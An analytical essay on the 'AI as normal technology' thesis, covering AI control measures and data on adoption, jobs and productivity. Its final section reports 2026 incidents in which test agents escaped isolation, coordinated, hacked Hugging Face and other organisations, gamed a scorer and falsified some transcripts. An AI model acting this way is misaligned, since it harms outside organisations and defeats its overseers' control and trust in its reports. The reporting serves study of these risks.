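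AI is one of these tools, so on this view an AI system should be compared with people who also have AI. Narayanan added on the podcast Hard Fork that a system's power depends partly on its environment, and that "environment is something that we control", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025). The title of The Ezra Klein Show's 9 October interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), comes from the same distinction.

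Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power and would concentrate on limiting AI's power. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, and they fear that people would then lose control, so they try to give the system harmless aims.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own discussion of chess shows a weakness in their comparison with people who have AI. A strong chess player with a program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. The pair is no weaker than the program, but only because the person has stopped contributing. They reply that few real tasks are like chess, because speed seldom matters so much and chance often limits how well anyone can do.

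A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, raises a similar problem about companies. It describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. Such an executive would keep the legal power to overrule the AI, but could lose the knowledge needed to use that power well.

### Work as the control of AI

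Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution involved manual labour, but many factory workers now program and monitor machines. People will also have to specify what they want, which can be surprisingly hard, as it can be when hiring an outside firm to write software.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making AI safer with methods from other kinds of engineering. A firm could give a coding agent access only to the files it needs, make its changes reversible, use a simpler program to monitor it for unusual activity, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a set limit. Narayanan and Kapoor see a limited role for safety training, which they regard as too easy to defeat, and for having a person approve every action, which they think either slows the work down or leads the person to approve actions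 without checking them.

These measures don't depend on the agent having good aims, so Narayanan and Kapoor think control is possible without solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. The measures fail if the agent finds a way around them, however, and this becomes harder to rule out as agents get better at finding flaws in software.

### Accidents, races, misuse and misalignment

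Narayanan and Kapoor hold the companies that build and use AI responsible for preventing accidents, and think the market will often give them reason to do so. In self-driving cars, Waymo, which was cautious, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety accounts for much of this difference in success. But companies neglect safety when other people suffer the harm, as American steamboat and meatpacking firms once did. Regulation can correct this by making firms pay for the harm they cause.

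"AI as Normal Technology" admits that social media went differently from cars. A car crash has an identifiable cause and damages the manufacturer at once, while researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do. The paper's optimism about accidents therefore applies mainly to harm that people can see and trace. An AI system that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people might escape the pressure that carmakers face.

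Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate misuse with a fraudster who asks a model for a persuasive email. The model can't distinguish this request from one for a marketing email, because the harm depends on what the fraudster does with the email. Training the model to refuse such requests would also block honest users. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff already stop many human fraudsters, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen these defences.

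"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a speculative risk. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Research might likewise show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. Distinguishing speculative risks from others is useful, but a speculative risk can still deserve precautions while the uncertainty remains.

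In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no one would give more important work to a robot that stole paperclips when sent to the shop. They treat deception, in which a system behaves well until it has power, as an engineering problem, and they expect better AI to help detect it. They worry more that the way people and companies use AI will lead to mass surveillance, greater inequality and the concentration of power.

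### Resilience instead of restriction

Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who may have a technology, for example through licences or a ban on models with publicly downloadable weights. They think the knowledge to build strong models is already too widespread for such limits to last. If only a few companies could offer AI, a flaw in one model could also affect everything that depended on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

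Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would help whether or not superintelligence is possible, such as a stronger free press, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Others could make a superintelligence harder to contain. Open models, for example, carry that risk, but they also reduce the power of a few companies and let more people build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course.

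In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of AI and jobs but argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it does the following:

- It restricts activity because of expected harm, before anyone has shown that the harm occurs.
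- It burdens people who didn't cause the harm, such as companies whose tools others might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. Even with this physical bottleneck, controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They also cite the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

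Narayanan and Kapoor support their case for resilience with the history of computer security. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders benefited because they could examine their own systems more closely than attackers could. The transition was still painful, and at one point 15-year-olds could take down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids lack good defences.

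Governments have neglected resilience because it requires many agencies to cooperate and legislatures to provide money, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This explanation is convincing, but it means that Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policy depends on governments becoming good at something they have mostly done badly. Restriction and resilience are compatible, since a restriction that gave governments six months could be valuable if they used the time to protect hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access may help in the short run.

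### What "normal" means

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that by "normal" they don't mean mundane or predictable, as many readers had assumed. They note that the effects of AI companions and of chatbots that flatter users surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted hadn't materialised. They write that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but it would not have conveyed that they reject the idea that AI is exceptional. In Thompson's summary of their view, even financial bubbles and monopolies are normal effects of a new technology, as with the railways and Standard Oil.

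The word "normal" is still disputed. Interviewing Narayanan for Persuasion (2026), Yascha Mounk sympathised with his doubts about hype, recalling a 2017 prediction that robots would be building skyscrapers within 18 months. But Mounk added that something on the scale of electricity still seems rather abnormal. Others reject the label from the opposite direction. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Audrey Watters (2026) objects to the word's rhetorical effect.

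### From the weak claim to the strong ones

The gap between the thesis and its conclusions matters more than the dispute over the title. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI affects society through deployment, which gives people many chances to intervene. They call this claim very weak, and they say in the guide that anyone who shares this view of cause and effect subscribes to their thesis. But the weak claim alone doesn't imply their other conclusions, which are that the large effects will take decades, that people can control AI without scientific breakthroughs, and that governments needn't take drastic measures.

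A causal chain can have many steps and still be fast. In the coding tool example, AI might also help build the product, train the programmers and plan the reorganisation. If every stage took a quarter as long, the process would last five years instead of 20, and every effect would still come through deployment. The philosopher Dan Williams told Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, that he expects a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time. Someone could hold this view and still accept the weak claim. The prediction that change will take decades needs separate evidence that organisations will remain slow, such as the history of electrification.

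Even with many chances to intervene, people may not take them, or their interventions may fail. Social media also affected society through deployment, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor base their confidence that AI can be controlled on evidence about particular safeguards and on the incentives of the firms that use them.

The weak claim also neither supports nor rules out drastic policy. A law that required a licence to release a powerful model would intervene at deployment, where intervention is possible according to the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such laws for other reasons. They think restrictions wouldn't last, would concentrate power and would limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. These are serious reasons, but someone who fully agrees with them about diffusion could still think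 a large enough danger justifies such laws.

One part of their restatement does separate their view from that of *AI 2027*. They say that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. This is a substantial claim, not a tautology, and much of the disagreement is about how many such limits there are and how well they will hold.

### Harm before diffusion

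Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks, like benefits, arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. One objection is that an AI system could cause harm from inside a laboratory, before its developer has sold it to anyone or any organisation has changed its procedures to use it. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the agents should have stayed in an environment without internet access but escaped and coordinated with each other.

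In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the general objection by treating an agent's escape and self-copying as a form of misalignment. The main defences are the ones they recommend against human attackers, such as secure networks and well-protected infrastructure. An escaped agent would still have to break into other people's systems, so its power would depend on its environment. They could also say that running an agent with tools, even in a test, is already a kind of deployment.

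The second answer preserves the weak claim but has a serious drawback. If a test counts as deployment, a capability can lead to harm within hours, and the developer may be the only one with a chance to intervene. The argument about the paperclip robot doesn't help either, because it assumes that a system has to earn people's trust before they give it important powers, but an agent that breaks into a computer gets access without anyone granting it.

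The first answer is better, but it makes safety depend on the balance between attackers and defenders instead of on slow diffusion. In the May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about human attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The same reasoning applies to an agent that acts without permission, so slow adoption in offices and hospitals offers little reassurance about what happens in a laboratory.

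### What would count against the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about recursive self-improvement. In the main text of the September guide, they apply their thesis even to this case, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul on 9 July, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He also explained why he wasn't very worried about it. The qualification is sensible, but it narrows the claim, since his opponents expect such a discontinuity.

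The guide also says that if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap. A dangerous agent could escape next year even if offices took 30 years to reorganise around AI, and then only the safety argument would have failed.

Some of their predictions can be tested directly. They would be wrong about human abilities if AI clearly beat trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interest. A model has talked people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, but they don't think this is enough, because people often give to charity anyway. Rapid adoption of AI in consequential work would also count against their view, especially if people supervised the systems poorly. In the June 2026 essay, they call the lack of data on poorly supervised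 use one of today's most critical gaps.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less specific about the timing of economic change. They said the world in 2027 would be much like 2025, but they decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. They plan instead to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that detects when agents become capable of transforming a particular field. They regard such abilities as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. If agents became able to transform accounting, for example, little change in accounting firms over the next ten years would support the thesis, while a reorganisation of most firms within two years would count heavily against it.

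## What data on use show about adoption, jobs and productivity

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics about how fast AI is spreading now, even when both sides cite the same survey. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed more than 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 (*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*). Headlines reported that about 40% had used generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised the survey's finding that people used it in only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours.

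### Fast and slow figures from one survey

The table shows how much the choice of measure matters. The first three figures are from August 2024, and the rest are from later versions of the paper.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Americans aged 18–64 who had used generative AI | 39.4% |
| Workers who had used it for their job | 28% |
| Workers who had used it for their job in the previous week | 24.2% |
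| Workers who used it every workday | 9–10% |
| Work hours in which people used it | 1–5% |
| Time saved, as a share of all work hours | 1.4% |

In a 40-hour week, 0.5–3.5% is 12 to 84 minutes of AI use, averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that this much use would raise labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, which follows if AI makes each assisted hour 25% more productive (0.5% × 25% = 0.125%). The 1.4% in the last row, about 34 minutes a week, comes from workers' own estimates of the time they saved.

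Bick and colleagues also compared generative AI with the personal computer, counting from each one's first mass-market product. Within two years, 40% of adults had used generative AI, while PCs had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that PCs were expensive and that their owners may have used them for many more hours. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that the PC is the wrong comparison because AI is more like search engines, social media or smartphones, which spread widely within years. It also objects that a survey of adults misses companies that run models automatically inside their own software.

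A later version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC, while its overall use had spread faster than that of either the PC or the internet. Much of AI's extra speed therefore seems to come from use outside work, where people can try a chatbot without changing how an organisation runs.

User counts are also hard to interpret. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that a social network is of little use until a person's friends join, that Netflix charged a subscription, and that Spotify was at first invitation-only. A year later, ChatGPT apparently had only about 200 million users. The guide also reports that almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, less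 than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. That changed when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so some of the delay came from the product's design and was easy to remove.

### Widespread but shallow

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) collected the newest survey data on what people use AI for at work. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, they surveyed about 5,000 people in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers gave their occupation and saw its ten most important tasks, according to a US government database. They then picked the tasks they did and those for which they regularly used generative AI.

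In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but more than 70% did in only one out of six. For two out of five tasks, more than 20% of the workers who do them used AI, and no task passed 70%. Use was highest in business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services and manual work. Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow" because in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the people doing the same work use AI for it.

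This is good evidence that people don't take up a capability as soon as it is available, but it doesn't show that adoption will stay slow. People with more experience of AI used it for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs included a task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that people only have to learn to use the tool once, and then find more uses for it. If they are right, people will use AI for more tasks even if the models don't improve.

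The survey also casts some doubt on the exposure scores that many studies of employment rely on. These scores use a list of an occupation's tasks to estimate how much AI could affect it. Depending on the score, they account for between 5% and 53% of the variation in actual use across occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than expected from their scores, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills.

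Records of chatbot conversations have a different weakness, because the software that sorts them usually can't identify the user's job. It labelled more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task that the database lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do so as part of another task, such as preparing a report or a contract.

### Firms and revenue

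The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. Until late 2025, it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. It then widened the question to any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping, and the figure rose to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording. With that wording, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The survey counts a shop with five employees the same as a company with 50,000, so the share of firms using AI can be much lower than the share of workers who use it.

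Large companies have moved faster. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of all the companies surveyed reported any effect on their operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. McKinsey sells advice on AI and its survey relies on managers' own accounts, so the lack of change in the profit figure is probably more informative than the reported growth in the use of agents.

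AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of these measures. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue (roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by 12) was more than $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. In August 2026, The Business Times reported that it was more than $40 billion. Revenue is better evidence of demand than the number of users, because customers chose to pay. But it doesn't measure what they gained, since it includes spending on failed experiments and on subscriptions that people hardly use.

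### Chatbot users in Denmark

Denmark has the best data for checking whether people who use AI earn more or work less. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered their survey, and Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours.

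The researchers compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT appeared. For example, if users' pay rose by 6% and non-users' by 5%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. The actual estimates for pay and hours were all close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity.

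Low use can't explain this result. Where employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, supplied their own version and provided training, 93% of workers had used a chatbot for work, 28% used one daily and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Even where employers did none of this, about 40% had used one.

Most users (85%) said they spent the time saved on other tasks. At workplaces with active programmes, about 17% of users had also taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Some users moved into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but too few moved to change the average.

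These results fit the normal-technology account closely, because organisations changed how they worked well before any effect on pay appeared. However, the records end in December 2024, before coding agents became common. The method could also miss a change that affected users and non-users equally, such as a fall in what clients everywhere will pay for bookkeeping.

### Young workers in the United States

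The most prominent evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that remained in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. If jobs in the exposed occupations had grown at the same rate as in the others, every 100 would have become 110, but they became 89. The shortfall is 21 out of 110, or 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

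The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, since exposed young workers have not left or lost their jobs at a higher rate. Base pay has hardly diverged, although the data exclude bonuses and shares. The data show no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the sample, so a large change for them barely affects the total.

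Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown AI to be the cause. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations falls from about 18 percentage points to 9. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be especially good at what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

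The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the ADP sample, it was 13 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and partly reflects revisions to the government survey. Even so, the discrepancy makes it risky to apply the 19% figure to the whole country.

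Their most direct evidence about the cause is that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly ask Claude to do a task for them, but not where they mostly use it to help with their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners. But the evidence relies on sorting chatbot conversations by occupation, which Bick and colleagues found unreliable.

### The remote-work explanation

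Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that many studies have mistaken the effects of working from home for those of AI. The same occupations tend to rank high on both remote work and exposure to AI. Software developers and management consultants are near the top on both measures, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. Remote work could hurt beginners even without AI, because managers find it harder to supervise and teach people they rarely meet.

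Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered AI and remote work separately, each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 also later hired relatively fewer junior workers, so the result doesn't depend only on which jobs people could do from home.

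*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel and two co-authors, 2026) estimates that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. The timing gives this explanation some support, because the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

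Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on their own data. Allowing for remote work narrowed the gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from about 18 percentage points to 15. A similar gap appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When the team copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as it could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring, so the disagreement seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements instead of payrolls, and defined "junior" by a person's position and work history instead of age.

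Remote work probably explains part of the decline, especially before 2023. It explains less convincingly why the gap kept growing into 2026, because the main shift to remote work happened in 2020. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study complicates the AI explanation. It also found falling employment among young people in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots were not responsible for the decline. AI could still have contributed if employers who had not adopted it stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer beginners. Neither study measured such expectations, so AI's share of the gap remains uncertain.

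### Programmers with and without AI

One would expect the largest effects in software, since programmers took up AI early and can often check its work by running it. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one.

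The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Before the trial, they had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust workers' estimates of the time AI saves them, including the 1.4% of work hours in the American survey and the reports from Denmark. However, the trial was small, and the programmers already knew their projects well.

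In February 2026, METR reported results from a new experiment with more recent tools. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although both estimates were also consistent with no effect. The experiment had also become hard to run because many programmers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these were probably the tasks on which it helped most. METR therefore thought the true gain was likely to be larger, but couldn't say by how much. About a year after the tools had slowed experienced programmers down, many were unwilling to do some tasks without them.

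### Where the extra code goes

Other studies measure what teams produce. He and colleagues (2026) found that pull requests doubled at a company that required its staff to use AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other programmers usually review before they accept it. MIT Sloan reported in September that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in releases, with no matching increase in downloads.

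Suppose, for example, that a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers have time to check 12. If AI doubles the number of changes to 20, the reviewers can still check only 12, so the team's output rises by 20% instead of 100%, and the backlog grows by eight changes a week. If the team then uses AI to review all 20, the next limit may be customers, who may not want new versions twice as often.

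The team could also release the eight changes without reviewing them. Output would double at once, but some errors would reach customers, and programmers would later spend time fixing them. In a count of pull requests or releases, this would look the same as a real improvement.

Competition can also cancel gains. If one side in a lawsuit uses AI to write a longer and better-researched argument, the other side can do the same, and both may end up working as hard as before. Lawyers produce more, but the public may not get better or cheaper justice. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes such arms races in law and scientific research.

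These examples explain why people can draw opposite conclusions from true figures. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* says that Claude wrote about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and treats such cases as evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about how much work a product still needs. The figure shows that a company can have AI write most of a product's code, but not how much more software Anthropic produced or how much time its engineers spent deciding what to build and checking the result.

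### How well gradual diffusion fits

The evidence for slow diffusion is strongest in the final outcomes. Years after ChatGPT appeared, total employment is growing in the ADP sample, most companies in McKinsey's survey report no effect on profits, and software releases have increased far less than the amount of code written. The Danish workplaces have new tasks and training but no measurable change in pay, much like factories in the early stages of electrification.

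The normal technology view fits the data on the early stages of adoption less well. Individuals took up generative AI faster than the PC or the internet. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, most employers in Denmark's exposed occupations had begun to encourage the use of chatbots or provide them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that none of this is diffusion as they define it, because diffusion requires organisations to change. Under that definition, fast adoption by individuals and even by employers hardly counts against their view. However, some Danish organisations had already begun to reorganise work, which weakens this defence a little.

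Some findings don't clearly favour either side. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while Acemoglu expected modest effects over a decade. So far, young people in jobs exposed to AI have fallen behind while overall employment has held up, which fits neither forecast well. Programmers have also believed that an AI tool was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, a result few people on either side expected.

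### Why the totals can't settle it

A large change will show up late in national statistics. The Danish study, published in March 2026, describes the labour market of December 2024, and the American Community Survey results also end in 2024. Newer tools can therefore spread widely before researchers measure the effects of older ones. Productivity figures may fall at first while firms spend time reorganising, as in the J-curve.

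There is also an arithmetical reason. Suppose people use AI in 2% of work hours in the first year, and it makes those hours 25% more productive. The table compares a future in which use doubles every year with one in which it levels off.

| Year | Hours with AI if use keeps doubling | Gain in productivity | Hours with AI if use levels off | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
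| 2 | 4% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 2% | 5% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 16% | 4% | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 32% | 8% | 6% | 1.5% |

The two futures are identical for the first two years, so national productivity in the second year alone couldn't show which one to expect. The early gains are also small enough for ordinary ups and downs in the economy to hide them. By the fifth year, one gain is more than five times the other.

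The table also assumes that AI keeps saving the same amount of time per hour of use. More reliable agents could raise that amount suddenly, and AI systems that automate AI research could bring such agents sooner. Even then, review, liability and customer demand could hold down the total, as they have so far in software. Repeated surveys of hours of use, combined with records of what teams finish, would show an acceleration earlier than national productivity figures would.

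## Reports of AI agents acting without permission

In 2026, several companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, often during the companies' own tests. These cases are relevant to the claims that large models are not agents and that people can keep AI under control by ordinary means.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case began with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test in July to measure what its models could do, so it left off some of the safeguards it applies to its products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

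OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

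| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity crashes a shared service; OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
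| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI didn't interrupt them. METR found that the attack wound down on 12 July when many of the agents' runs ended, but could not establish why. The remaining agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster before the company stopped the tests and quarantined the main model responsible.

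Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The people who handled the crash in early July didn't know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. This was a familiar organisational failure that could have happened with any dangerous equipment.

### What the agents were after

METR found that some tasks were impossible because the flaw agents had to use could not produce a successful attack. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to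 look up solutions, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained the flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to reinforcement learning. During a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to find hidden files or inspect the scoring code became more common, and training then reinforced them. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was over 40 times as likely to come up as any other. Rewards for success and tasks with no legitimate solution together explain much of what happened, without assuming that the agents wanted power.

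The claim that large models are not agents is hard to defend for systems like these. They acted on a changing environment and revised their plans as results came in. Some also stopped working on their own tasks and, without being asked, began collecting access and information for the group. Still, most of this activity was aimed at a passing score, a goal that came from the task and the training. So the agents clearly set themselves new intermediate goals, but it is unclear whether any had a new final goal.

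The transcripts can't settle this. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board, but such words are weak evidence of excitement. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Rao notes in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* that there is too much evidence for the human investigators to read.

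METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions about the text, but it stands by its conclusions.

### How often agents do this

The 700 agents that joined the attack were 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, or 1.4% if it launched 50,000. These rates can mislead because the agents influenced each other, so the 700 are closer to a single incident than to 700 independent cases. One agent concluded in its reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, so it paused, but it resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others declined to take part, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't."

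The test was also unusual because it combined impossible tasks with reduced safeguards and a very persistent research model. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The problem extends beyond one test. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Anthropic's agents hacked four companies and Meta's hacked one. Anthropic's first disclosure, on 30 July, concerned three organisations that its models had breached during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI's agents also hacked a German wiki and uploaded some 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a public collection of code that many programmers use. The researchers who uncovered the RubyGems case called the packages malicious, while OpenAI called its agents' actions "benign".

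Outsiders reported both of these cases before OpenAI confirmed them, so a count based on companies' disclosures is probably too low. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log every incident and independent researchers to investigate or review the most serious ones. Companies would also have to record how many agents ran without incident for anyone to calculate how often agents misbehave.

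### A warning shot or poor engineering

Critics of the normal-technology view say that systems pursuing goals nobody authorised are unlike any earlier tool. A faulty electric motor can start a fire, but it doesn't try to bypass the fuse. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in The Nation. She fears that future groups of agents will hide their activity better, so there may not be another warning this clear. The careers charity 80,000 Hours draws a similar conclusion in *'Warning shots' for AI*, whose full title adds "we are losing control of AI agents".

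The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the groups of agents "secret AI civilizations". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorses the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objections to this language. Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies must greatly improve their testing, but he called Patel's summary "dangerously misleading". Seth seems right, because the case for taking the attack seriously doesn't depend on the agents having a society or feelings.

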